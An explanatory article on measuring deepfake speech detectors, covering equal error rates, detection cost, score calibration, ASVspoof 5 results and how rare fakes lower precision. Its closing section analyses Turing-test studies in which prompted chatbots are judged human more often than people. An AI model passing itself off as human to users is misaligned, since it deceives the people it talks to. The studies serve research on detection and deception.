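A bank that installs a detector has to choose a threshold before the first call comes in. It can't use the threshold from a published equal error rate (EER), because researchers find that threshold using the correct answers.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, took a widely used detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and set its threshold where the two error rates on the 2019 test clips were equal, at 0.21 percent. On In-the-Wild, the collection of online celebrity recordings, the detector's EER was 11.2 percent, but at the 2019 threshold it rejected 78.7 percent of the real clips and missed 0.3 percent of the fakes. On a sample from the 2021 deepfake task, its EER was 7.9 percent, but at the 2019 threshold it rejected 33.9 percent of the real clips. The detector still gave most real clips higher scores than most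 fakes, but many real clips scored below the 2019 threshold.

### Putting a cost on errors

Wang and colleagues replaced the EER with a detection cost as the main measure for stand-alone detectors in ASVspoof 5, because the EER relies on a threshold found after the answers are known and weights both errors equally. Speaker verification researchers had made the same change long before, according to *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020).

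The average cost per clip depends on how common each kind of clip is, how often the detector gets it wrong, and how much the error costs:

cost of a false alarm × share of real clips × false alarm rate + cost of a miss × share of fakes × miss rate

Dividing by the cost of a miss times the share of fakes gives a simpler formula:

cost = β × false alarm rate + miss rate

β = (cost of a false alarm × share of real clips) / (cost of a miss × share of fakes)

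(The ASVspoof papers swap the names of the two errors.)

Wang and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of clips are fake and that a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. That makes β equal to (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05), or 1.90. Real clips are 19 times as common as fake ones, so one percentage point of false alarms adds 1.9 times as much to the total cost as one point of misses, even though each miss costs more. A detector with a 4 percent rate for each error has a cost of 1.90 × 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.116.

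Accepting every clip has a cost of 1 and rejecting every clip has a cost of 1.90, so a detector with a cost above 1 is worse than no detector. With these settings, the detector that Zhou and Wang tested would have a cost of 1.50 on In-the-Wild at its old threshold and 0.32 at its EER threshold.

Other users would need a different β. If a bank expects one fake in 1,000 calls and thinks missing a fake costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, its β is about 10. If a newsroom expects half the recordings it receives to be fake and considers both errors equally bad, its β is 1. A detector that suits the newsroom may be a poor choice for the bank, so a ranking by cost applies only to users whose assumptions resemble the organisers'.

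### Minimum cost and actual cost

The minimum cost is a detector's cost on a test at the best threshold, chosen after the answers are known. The actual cost is its cost at a threshold fixed before the test. The difference between them is the extra cost that results from setting the threshold without the answers.

The invented detector from the section on equal error rates, which scored ten real and ten fake clips, shows the difference between actual and minimum cost. With β at 1.90, its best threshold is 37, where it misses 40 percent of the fakes and raises no false alarms, for a cost of 0.40, compared with 0.58 at its EER threshold of 55. If a user sets the threshold to 37 and then switches to the microphone that adds 30 points to every score, the detector misses 90 percent of the fakes and the actual cost rises to 0.90. The minimum cost is still 0.40, because a threshold of 67 would restore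 the old result.

ASVspoof 5 ranked detectors by minimum cost. This measure weights errors by their seriousness, but its threshold is still chosen using the correct answers, so it addresses only one of the organisers' two objections to the EER. The organisers published the actual cost only as a secondary measure.

### Scores as evidence

To calculate the actual cost, the organisers applied the same threshold, −ln β = −0.64, to every team's scores. This threshold makes sense only if the scores are log-likelihood ratios.

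The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the evidence in a clip if the clip is real, divided by its probability if the clip is fake. Forensic examiners use a ratio of the same form to compare speakers. A ratio of 9 favours real speech, 1/9 favours fake speech equally strongly, and 1 favours neither. Their natural logarithms are 2.20, −2.20 and 0.

Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, derive the decision rule for voice logins, and the same reasoning works for a detector alone. A user should accept a clip when rejecting it would cost more on average:

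cost of a false alarm × share of real clips × probability of the evidence if real > cost of a miss × share of fakes × probability of the evidence if fake

Dividing both sides by the right-hand side gives β × likelihood ratio > 1. The user should therefore accept any clip with a likelihood ratio above 1/β, or a log-likelihood ratio above −log β. With β at 1.90, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 0.53. A clip can pass even when the evidence slightly favours fake speech, because fakes are assumed to be rare. The bank with a β of 10 would use a log-likelihood ratio threshold of −2.30. Both users can set their thresholds without labelled clips or changes to the detector.

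The rule works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they correctly represent the strength of the evidence. Scores near 2.20, for example, should be nine times as common among real clips as among fakes. *QBFF* (2026) explains calibration in terms of probabilities: about 90 percent of the recordings that a detector rates as 90 percent likely to be real should be real.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, written Cllr, measures the quality of such scores over all thresholds instead of one. Each clip receives a penalty in bits:

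penalty for a real clip = log₂(1 + 1/ratio)

penalty for a fake clip = log₂(1 + ratio)

Cllr is the average penalty for real clips plus the average penalty for fakes, divided by two. Here is an invented example with four clips:

| Clip | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 9 | 0.15 |
| Real | 3 | 0.42 |
| Fake | 1/9 | 0.15 |
| Fake | 3 | 2.00 |

The average penalty is 0.28 for real clips and 1.08 for fakes, so Cllr, the mean of the two, is 0.68. Most of that comes from the last clip, whose ratio favored the wrong answer. If that ratio had been 99, the penalty would have been 6.64 and Cllr would have risen to 1.84. A detector that gives every clip a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1.

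A detector with a Cllr of 1 or more can still separate real speech from fake speech well. T17, an ASVspoof 5 entry, had a Cllr of 2.32 but an EER of 5.99 percent, so it ranked real and fake clips in nearly the right order, but its scores were much too extreme or shifted well away from the correct values. Wang and colleagues write that systems with a Cllr of 1 or more do no better than a coin toss, which is true only for someone who treats the scores as calibrated likelihood ratios.

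### T45 and T27

Two entries in the open condition of ASVspoof 5, which allowed outside speech and pretrained models, show how far a detector's calibration can diverge from its ability to separate real speech from fake.

| | T45 | T27 |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 2.59% | 3.42% |
| Minimum cost | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Actual cost | 1.000 | 0.138 |
| Cllr | 0.79 | 0.19 |

T45 won because it had the lowest minimum cost. But all its scores lay between 0 and 1, above the fixed threshold of −0.64, so at that threshold it accepted every clip as real, including all the fakes. Its actual cost was 1, the same as having no detector.

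Wang and colleagues thought T45's scores were likely probabilities, so they converted each score y with the logit function, log(y / (1 − y)). This turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.20 and 0.01 into −4.60. After the conversion, only clips with an original score above about 0.34 pass the threshold. This removed most of the problem. The order of the clips didn't change, so the EER and the minimum cost stayed the same.

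The logit function doesn't always produce a likelihood ratio, because a probability also reflects how common real clips were in training. The ASVspoof 5 training set has almost nine fakes for every real clip, so a detector trained on it without adjustment would tend to give logits about 2.2 too low. Chen, Wu and colleagues, who built T45, weighted the two classes during training to make up for the imbalance (*USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge*, 2024). This weighting may be why the plain conversion worked so well.

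*Exploring WavLM Back-ends for Speech Spoofing and Deepfake Detection* (Stourbe, Miara and colleagues, 2024) describes how the T27 team calibrated its scores before submitting them. The team set aside 23,089 real and 80,770 fake development clips for this and used logistic regression. For a single detector, logistic regression finds the two numbers a and b that make a × score + b the best log-likelihood ratio on labelled clips. T27 combined three detectors, so each had its own multiplier. The final test had new speakers and new attacks, but the actual cost there was only 0.044 above the minimum.

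Other entries had results like T45's. In the results Wang and colleagues published in 2024, 14 of the 34 open entries had an actual cost of 1.000, including three of the top four. The winner of the closed condition, T32, had a minimum cost of 0.244 and an actual cost of 0.996. T24, which came third, had a minimum cost of 0.2975 and an actual cost of 0.2976, and would have won if entries had been ranked by actual cost.

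Teams had little reason to calibrate their scores, since the organisers encouraged log-likelihood ratios but did not require them, and the ranking ignored calibration. One of Rohdin and colleagues' detectors had a minimum cost of 0.085 and an actual cost of 0.110 on the development clips. When they rescaled its scores and those of two other detectors to a common range and averaged them, the minimum cost fell to 0.069, which helped in the ranking, but the actual cost rose to 1.000. Wang and colleagues say that future rounds may use a calibration-sensitive measure as the main metric.

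### Whether calibration survives new data

Good calibration on one set of clips is useful only if it carries over to others. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, calibrated a detector on the ASVspoof 5 development clips. The detector's actual cost was 0.047 on those clips and 0.224 on the final test, where it would have been 0.417 without calibration.

The cost rose from 0.047 to 0.224 mainly because the detector separated real and fake speech less well, rather than because of poor calibration. Its EER rose from 1.2 to 8.1 percent between the two sets. With the challenge's settings, an EER of 8.1 percent means a cost of 0.234 at the EER threshold, which can be found only once the answers are known. The threshold fixed in advance did slightly better. The scores were less reliable at other thresholds. Cllr was 0.56 on the final test, about twice what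 well-calibrated scores with that EER would give if real and fake scores formed bell curves of equal width.

Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *SpAArSIST*, tested a bigger change of data. They trained detectors on ASVspoof 5 and compared 22 versions on both its final test and In-the-Wild. These are the costs for four of them:

| Version | ASVspoof 5, minimum | ASVspoof 5, actual | In-the-Wild, minimum | In-the-Wild, actual |
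|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.129 | 0.272 | 0.133 | 0.291 |
| Ranked first overall | 0.146 | 0.156 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Lowest EER on In-the-Wild | 0.153 | 1.900 | 0.064 | 1.876 |
| A heavily simplified version | 0.142 | 0.232 | 0.389 | 0.864 |

The version with the lowest EER on In-the-Wild rejected nearly every real clip there. It had also rejected every real clip in ASVspoof 5, so the new data did not cause the problem. For the first three versions in the table, the gap between minimum and actual cost was similar on both tests, so a check on ASVspoof 5 would have given a fair idea of their calibration on In-the-Wild. The fourth version's gap grew from 0.09 on ASVspoof 5 to 0.48 on In-the-Wild. The top-ranked version's small gap also makes it look somewhat better calibrated than it is, because Firc and colleagues ranked the versions partly by calibration on In-the-Wild.

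These results are much better than those of Zhou and Wang, whose detector was trained on the uniform studio recordings of ASVspoof 2019. How they set the threshold may also have contributed to the difference. Their detector made so few errors on the 2019 clips that a considerably lower threshold might have worked almost as well there and accepted many more of the celebrity recordings, but a user with only the 2019 clips could not have known that.

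Changing a detector's training data can shift its best threshold considerably, even when the design stays the same. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), the EER threshold was −1.38 after training on one dataset and 1.45 after training on another. With a neutral threshold, one version made most of its errors on real speech and the other on fake speech.

Zhou and Wang also tried seven ways to correct a detector using unlabeled new clips. One treated the highest-scoring quarter of the clips as real and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then adjusted the scores to fit. On In-the-Wild, this reduced the share of real clips rejected from 78.7 to 47.3 percent, while the miss rate rose only to 1.5 percent. On the 2021 sample, it made the detector accept every clip. Only 3.8 percent of those clips were real, so most of the quarter it treated as real was fake.

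Another method, which rescaled the scores to a standard average and spread, made the detector reject 89.9 percent of the real celebrity clips. None of the methods that Zhou and Wang tried on both collections reduced errors on both. But they tested only one detector, and a method that first estimates the share of fakes might do better.

A bank can collect plenty of genuine calls, so it could choose a threshold that rejects 1 percent of them. This sets the false alarm rate without any examples of fakes. The bank would have to do this again with new calls after changing its phone system, and it still wouldn't know how many fakes the detector misses, because it can't collect examples from synthesis systems that attackers have yet to use.

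### Reporting the two errors separately

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for testing how well biometric systems detect attacks presented to a sensor such as a camera or microphone. Testers report two error rates, so they don't have to choose a β. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the miss rate, the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the false alarm rate, the share of genuine attempts that the system classifies as attacks.

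Testers calculate the APCER separately for each kind of attack, so a low rate on easily detected attacks cannot hide a high rate on harder ones. Readers can then weight the published rates by how much each kind of error matters to them. But the rates depend on a threshold, and they predict performance in use only if the tester chose the threshold without looking at the test results.

### Detectors combined with speaker verification

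A voice login has to reject both impostors who speak in their own voice and fakes that imitate the customer. Speaker verification software is designed to stop the impostors, and the detector to stop the fakes. A bank cares mainly about how well the combination works.

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a cost for any system that gives each call a single score, however it is built. For ASVspoof 5, the organisers assumed that 94.05 percent of callers are customers, 0.95 percent are impostors and 5 percent are fakes, and that wrongly accepting a caller costs ten times as much as wrongly rejecting one. The formula then becomes:

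cost = 1.58 × share of customers rejected + 0.16 × share of impostors accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

The organisers' speaker verification program had an EER of only 5 percent against impostors, but its minimum joint cost was 0.69 without a detector. The best entries reduced this to 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open one.

An older measure, the tandem detection cost, applies to systems with a separate detector and verification program. *t-DCF* (2018) introduced it and used it to re-examine leading detectors from the first two ASVspoof rounds. The detectors were hard to tell apart when fakes were assumed to be rare, but when fakes were assumed to be more common, the detectors ranked differently than they did by EER. The tandem equal error rate of Kinnunen and colleagues requires no assumptions about costs. It is the error rate at the pair of thresholds where the system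 rejects customers, accepts impostors and accepts fakes at the same rate.

Some researchers also report an EER that treats impostors and fakes as one group. This EER depends on the ratio of impostors to fakes in the test and does not account for the costs of errors, so *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026) also reports the joint cost.

These measures can give different rankings. In the closed condition, T47 had a lower tandem cost and tandem EER than T24, but T24 had the lower joint cost. The joint cost also depends on how well a team combines the two programs' scores.

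Adding the two scores is a common way to combine them, but it can let a good clone through. Suppose the verification program gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of the customer's voice, and the detector gives a ratio of 0.1 for real speech. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, which gives 100 and suggests accepting the call. Rohdin and colleagues derive a better rule:

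combined ratio = 1 / (share of impostors / speaker ratio + share of fakes / detector ratio)

Under the ASVspoof 5 settings, the two shares are 16 and 84 percent of the unwanted callers. The combined ratio is 0.12, below the 0.63 needed to accept the call. No matter how closely the voice matches, the combined ratio cannot exceed the detector's ratio divided by 0.84.

This rule requires calibrated scores from both programs. In *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), the detector's raw scores had an arbitrary scale and a high Cllr, and calibration reduced the Cllr substantially. But ASVspoof 5 ranked the combined systems by the minimum joint cost, with the threshold chosen after the answers were known, so its results do not show how well a bank would do with a threshold set in advance.

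## How rare fakes change what an alarm means

A bank with a well-chosen threshold still has to decide what to do when the detector flags a call as fake. To decide, it needs to know the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on the two error rates and on the base rate, the share of fakes among all calls.

Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of fakes and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of real calls, and a bank receives a million calls. If one call in 1,000 is fake, the detector catches 990 of the 1,000 fakes and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 real calls. Only 990 of its 10,980 alarms are correct, or 9 percent. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

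| Share of calls that are fake | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |

The detector is 99 percent accurate in every row. Concluding from this that 99 percent of its alarms are correct is the base-rate fallacy.

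Bayes' rule gives the precision for any detector. With p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate:

precision = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

The top line is the share of all calls that are fake and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that are flagged. The rule is often easier to use with odds:

odds that a flagged call is fake = [p / (1 − p)] × [h / f]

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that the speech is fake by 0.99/0.01, or 99. That is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, they rise only to about 1 to 101.

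For half of the alarms to be correct, f must equal h × p / (1 − p). With one fake in 10,000 calls, that is 0.99/9,999, or about 0.01 percent, which is one hundredth of this detector's false alarm rate. Catching every fake would only raise the detector's precision from 0.98 to 0.99 percent.

A false alarm rate this low is also hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n rule, the bank would need about 30,000 real calls with no false alarms, or about 47,000 with one. The calls would also have to be independent and typical of the bank's customers. The main ASVspoof 5 test set has more than enough real clips, but they come from only 737 speakers reading audiobooks.

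### The argument in computer security

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks, and credited the idea to earlier papers by Matthews. Axelsson imagined a small network that records 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

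Axelsson thought the person watching the alarms would stop taking them seriously well before that. No one had tested this with security staff, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this. Axelsson mentions old advice that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

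Axelsson recommended comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions a user expects to catch, not with the amount of harmless activity. If one call in 10,000 to a bank is fake and the bank's detector flags 1 percent of real callers, it flags about 100 real callers for every fake it catches. The bank may still think the detector works well if it looks only at the 1 percent rate.

Useful detectors may still be possible despite this argument. Axelsson's numbers were assumptions, and a few of the intrusion detectors that other researchers had tested came close to the required false alarm rate. Others had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

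### Precision in deepfake research

In 2020 Facebook ran a public contest to detect face-swapped videos. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, argued that precision is the best guide to how a detector will do when it searches a large collection of ordinary videos. They thought that fewer than one such video in a million might be a deepfake. A test set with that mix would be impractically large, so they proposed counting each false alarm more than once:

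weighted precision = correct alarms / (correct alarms + α × false alarms)

Here α is the ratio of real to fake videos in actual use, divided by the same ratio in the test. On internet videos, the winning detector had a precision of 54 percent at a threshold that caught 90 percent of the fakes. With α at 100, its weighted precision would be about 1.2 percent. The organisers ranked the entries by log loss, which penalises confident wrong answers, because weighted precision can be extremely small and noisy.

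The correction matters even more for speech, because the test sets contain so many fakes. The main ASVspoof 5 test set has about four fakes for every real clip. If a detector misclassified 3.3 percent of real clips and 3.3 percent of fakes, 99 percent of its alarms would be correct on that test set, but only about 3 percent would be correct if one call in 1,000 were fake.

Layton, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, compared 23 deepfake speech datasets with 15 datasets for intrusion detection. The speech datasets typically consisted of 88 percent fakes, while most of the intrusion datasets consisted mainly of harmless traffic. The researchers also retrained several detectors on ASVspoof data and calculated their precision at different base rates. These are the results for two of them on the 2021 deepfake task:

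| | Detector based on wav2vec 2.0 | LFCC-GMM, a simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 4.1% | 25.5% |
| Fakes caught | 99.9% | 44.9% |
| Real clips flagged | 26.9% | 8.8% |
| Precision, 1 fake in 10 | 29.2% | 36.2% |
| Precision, 1 fake in 100 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The baseline had by far the worse equal error rate (EER) but the better precision. Layton and colleagues take this as evidence that the EER does not show how a detector will behave. But they used a standard threshold of 0.5 for both detectors, which suited the wav2vec detector badly. At its EER threshold, that detector would have a precision of about 19 percent with one fake in 100, nearly four times the baseline's. The comparison is therefore better evidence for choosing thresholds carefully than for preferring the simpler baseline.

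Layton and colleagues also imagined a call centre that receives 4,400 calls a month, about four of them fake. The wav2vec detector would catch all four but flag 1,182 real calls, so about one alarm in 300 would be correct (the paper's abstract gives one in 333). The baseline would catch two of the four. The paper lists 38 false alarms for the baseline, but its false alarm rate of 8.8 percent implies about 387, which also fits the reported precision of 0.47 percent. Even at its EER threshold, the wav2vec detector would flag about 180 real calls a month, and only one alarm in 50 would be correct.

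Layton and colleagues changed the threshold of another detector, RawNet2, so that it flagged 1 percent of real clips instead of 36 percent. At a base rate of about one fake in 1,000 clips, its precision rose from 0.26 to 4.9 percent, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 96 to 53 percent.

They also tried training RawNet2 on more real speech. As the share of fakes in its training data fell from 90 to 25 percent, its false alarm rate on a collection of real speech fell from 54.4 to 0.09 percent. This probably overstates the benefit, because the extra training speech came from LibriSpeech, which also supplied part of the test collection, and the detector may have learned to recognise the source. The test also did not measure how many fakes the detector would have caught, because the collection contained none.

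### When the error rates are wrong

These calculations assume that a detector makes as many errors on a bank's calls as it did in testing. T27, the well-calibrated ASVspoof 5 entry, had an EER of 3.3 percent on a sample from the challenge and 13.4 percent on the celebrity recordings of In-the-Wild, according to Wang and colleagues. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 calls are fake, the 5 percent base rate that the challenge assumed:

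| | Fakes caught | Real calls flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% of each error | 484 | 314 | 61% |
| 13.4% of each error | 433 | 1,270 | 25% |

When both error rates quadruple, alarms go from usually right to usually wrong. Nearly all of this change comes from additional false alarms, because the detector still catches most fakes.

Both rows assume the ideal threshold for the recordings, which a bank would not know. At its old threshold, the detector that Zhou and Wang tested caught 99.7 percent of the fakes but also flagged 78.7 percent of the real celebrity clips. If 5 percent of the clips were fake, its precision would be 6.3 percent, hardly better than the 5 percent expected from flagging clips at random.

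### How common fake calls are

Nobody has a good estimate of how many phone calls contain fake speech. Layton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no study had measured how common deepfakes are on the internet either. For their call centre, they derived a rate of one in 1,074 from a general benchmark for call-centre fraud, so that rate includes fraudsters who speak in their own voices.

Most published figures come from companies that sell fraud protection, and they measure different things. Pindrop estimated that fraudulent calls to contact centres rose from one in 1,200 in 2021 to one in 756 by the end of 2023, according to Biometric Update. That estimate covers all fraud, not just fake voices. Even if every fraudulent call had used a fake voice, and a detector missed only 1 percent of fake voices and flagged only 1 percent of real ones, about 12 percent of the calls it flagged would have been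 fake.

Other figures describe growth, but precision depends on the share of calls that are fake. Pindrop found a 680 percent rise in "deepfake activity" in one year, based on more than 1.2 billion calls. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Voice and Virtual Meeting Fraud Surges 1000%+* reports a later Pindrop figure, a 1,210 percent increase in AI-enabled fraud during 2025. Increases this large can still leave the share small. If one call in 100,000 had been fake, a 680 percent rise would have brought the share to about one in 13,000.

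The highest estimate comes from the call-protection company Hiya, which found AI-generated audio in 25 percent of 8,455 calls. But Hiya collected these calls with a honeypot, a set of phone numbers meant to attract unwanted callers, so the share among ordinary calls is probably much lower. Not all of the AI calls were attempts at deception. In a subset that Hiya examined more closely, 55 percent were fraud and 35 percent were nuisance calls.

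Surveys count people instead of calls. OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), an AI-written summary in a database of AI incidents, says deepfake calls targeted a quarter of Americans in the past year. The figure seems to rest on people's own reports, which leave out any fakes they did not notice and may include real voices they mistook for fakes. Even if the figure is correct, fake calls could be rare. If everyone received 1,000 calls in a year, and a quarter of people received one fake call each, one call in 4,000 would be fake.

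Official statistics may improve. The FBI added a section on AI fraud to its annual Internet Crime Report in 2026, according to U.S. Bank. But the report is based on complaints, which do not show how many calls were genuine.

Running a detector on a large sample of calls would not settle the question by itself, because the detector's false alarms count as fakes. The share of calls it flags is:

share flagged = p × h + (1 − p) × f

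A detector with 1 percent of each error would flag 1.01 percent of calls if one in 10,000 were fake, and 1 percent if none were. Solving for p corrects for this:

p = (share flagged − f) / (h − f)

When fakes are rare, however, the accuracy of the estimated base rate depends almost entirely on knowing f exactly. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is fake and the false alarm rate is actually 1 percent. Researchers who assumed 0.9 percent would calculate a base rate of about one in 900, about eleven times the true rate, and researchers who assumed 1.1 percent would calculate a negative base rate. Checking a random sample of the flagged calls by other means, such as contacting the callers, would give a better estimate.

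### Listeners who do not expect a fake

Fakes are usually far more common in listening tests than in phone calls. Many tests use equal numbers of real and fake clips, and in Erscoi and Kinnunen's test, three quarters of the clips were partly or wholly synthetic. Erscoi and Kinnunen call for studies of people who do not know they might hear synthetic speech.

Listeners' suspicions, like detectors' alarms, are less likely to be correct when fakes are rare. In the real-or-AI test by Barrington and colleagues, listeners called 60.8 percent of the clones and 32.6 percent of the real voices AI-generated. At those rates, 65 percent of "AI" answers are correct if half of the voices are clones, but only about one in 540 is correct if one voice in 1,000 is a clone.

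Signal detection theory predicts that sensible listeners will also change how they answer. In the theory's equal-width model, an impression that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint between the two bell curves is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from fake speech as from real speech. A listener who wants to keep the cost of errors low should answer "fake" when this ratio exceeds β, the weight on false alarms in the detection cost. The best criterion is therefore:

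c = ln β / d′

If half the clips are fake and both errors are equally harmful, β is 1 and the best criterion is zero. If 5 percent are fake, β is 19. Barrington and colleagues' listeners had a sensitivity of 0.73, so their best criterion would be 4.0, at which they would catch about one fake in 8,000. They would make the fewest mistakes by accepting nearly every clip as real. If 5 percent are fake but a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, β drops to 1.9 and the best criterion to 0.88, at which they would catch 30 percent of the fakes and wrongly flag 11 percent of the real clips.

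Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Speech may not work the same way, and the evidence from the most relevant experiments is mixed. Groh and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fabricated speeches among the political speeches that people judged, and found no statistically significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fabricated ones. That fits the theory, in which rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity. But an experiment in which each person judges a few dozen speeches cannot reproduce a base rate of one in 1,000. The type of fake did make a difference, and Sun and colleagues note that participants found deepfakes with text-to-speech audio harder to identify than versions voiced by an actor.

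Whether people expect fakes seems to matter more. In the experiment by Prudký, Firc and Malinka, nobody reacted to a fake voice message during a conversation, although most participants could pick it out once they knew the experiment's purpose. Some may have noticed something odd and kept quiet. Sun and colleagues also describe a later study by Malinka and others (2024), which found that recognition depended on what people knew in advance about possible fakes and on the quality of the fake audio. Tests that tell listeners to expect fakes therefore probably overstate how well people would detect one in an unexpected phone call.

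### When an alarm is worth more

The low precision in these examples comes from screening every call, which many users do not do. Dolhansky and colleagues accept that precision in ordinary traffic matters less when experts have already picked out a suspicious video and want a detector's score as extra evidence. Layton and colleagues give an example with images from known fake-news sites, half of which they assume are fake. One threshold catches 450 of 500 fakes with a precision of 99.89 percent, and a stricter one catches 415 with a precision of 99.99 percent. They prefer the first because false alarms are so rare at either threshold that catching more fakes matters more.

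A bank could likewise run its detector only on requests to send a large sum to a new account. If one such request in 20 came from a fake voice, a detector that missed 1 percent of fake voices and flagged 1 percent of real ones would have a precision of 84 percent. The bank would need evidence for that base rate, though, and attackers might switch to requests the bank does not check, such as changing the phone number on an account.

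Low precision is also acceptable when checking an alarm is cheap. If a check costs $5 and 9 percent of alarms are correct, the bank spends about $55 for each fake it catches, far less than it could lose to a large fraudulent transfer. At a precision of 1 percent, the cost is about $510. The calculation leaves out the annoyance to customers, which depends on whether the bank asks them an extra question or freezes their accounts.

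Repeated alarms can also help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. If one call in 10,000 is fake and the detector misses 1 percent of fakes and flags 1 percent of real calls, two independent alarms would raise the chance that the caller is fake from 0.01 percent to about 50 percent, because each alarm multiplies the odds by 99.

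But two alarms on the same caller are rarely independent. If a customer's cheap microphone causes one false alarm, it will probably cause another. If half of the real callers who trigger one false alarm would also trigger a second, the second alarm only doubles the odds that the caller is fake, which raises the chance to about 2 percent.

One of the free tools that Tuquero tried gave a 69.7 percent likelihood that the Biden robocall was AI-generated. If the tool was well calibrated for an even mix of real and fake clips, that score multiplies the odds of a fake by 69.7/30.3, or 2.3. If one call in 1,000 is fake, a random call with that score would still have only a 0.23 percent chance of being fake. But someone who already thought the chance was 90 percent, because of the suspicious script, should raise it to 95 percent. A bank can get much stronger evidence from a different kind of check,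 such as ringing the customer back on the number it has on file, because the bad microphone or unfamiliar synthesis system that can mislead a detector does not affect whether the customer confirms the request.

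## What carries over to tests of other kinds of AI deception

Researchers who study AI deception also test whether people can tell a chatbot from a person, and whether a detector can tell when a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is lying. Most lessons from speech tests apply directly to chatbot tests, because researchers know which messages came from a machine. They are harder to apply to lie detection, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise.

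### Passing as a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), judges chatted by text with both at once and then picked the one they thought was the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that in five-minute chats, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character.

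Judges who noticed no difference would have picked the AI half the time. In a test with pairs, sensitivity (d′) is √2 × z(share correct), which gives the values below. A negative value means judges usually mistook the AI for the person.

| AI partner | Judges picked the AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | 0.43 |
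| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 1.14 |

The 73 percent rate therefore shows that GPT-4.5's messages differed from the real person's in some way that judges took as a sign of a human. Reversing the judges' answers would have identified the real person 73 percent of the time, almost as often as the judges' own answers did in the games with ELIZA (77 percent). Lavan and colleagues tested whether cloned voices were also judged human more often than real ones and found that they were not.

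Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges take it for the human at least 50 percent of the time. That makes sense if the question is whether a machine can fool people, since a scammer would do better with 73 percent than with 50. It is the wrong rule for a claim that nobody could tell the difference, for which LLaMa's 56 percent is better evidence than 73 percent because it is closer to chance. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing used a third criterion, whether judges would be wrong as often as when a man pretends to be a woman, and that the often-quoted figure of 70 percent comes from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

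*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the judges tended to answer "human" when a partner made small typing errors, did not know something or avoided sounding formal. This likely caused their mistakes, because GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person who knew internet slang and may have shown more of these signs than the real people did. The "ums" in the scripts for AI scam calls had a similar effect on listeners.

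Judges still often mistook AI for a person in longer chats. In a second experiment, 205 new participants had fifteen-minute chats. When the models were given a persona, judges picked GPT-5 over the real person 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA only 17 percent of the time.

### One partner at a time

Other Turing tests give the judge a single partner, either a person or an AI. The results then depend on how readily judges answer "human", as they do in a real-or-fake listening test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, GPT-4o passed as human 77 percent of the time and real people 71 percent. With the AI as the signal, the hit rate is 23 percent and the false alarm rate 29 percent, so d′ is −0.19 and c is 0.65. The judges could hardly tell GPT-4o from people, and they leaned strongly toward "human" with both. GPT-4o's higher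 pass rate therefore doesn't show that it is more convincing than GPT-4.5, which passed 73 percent of the time.

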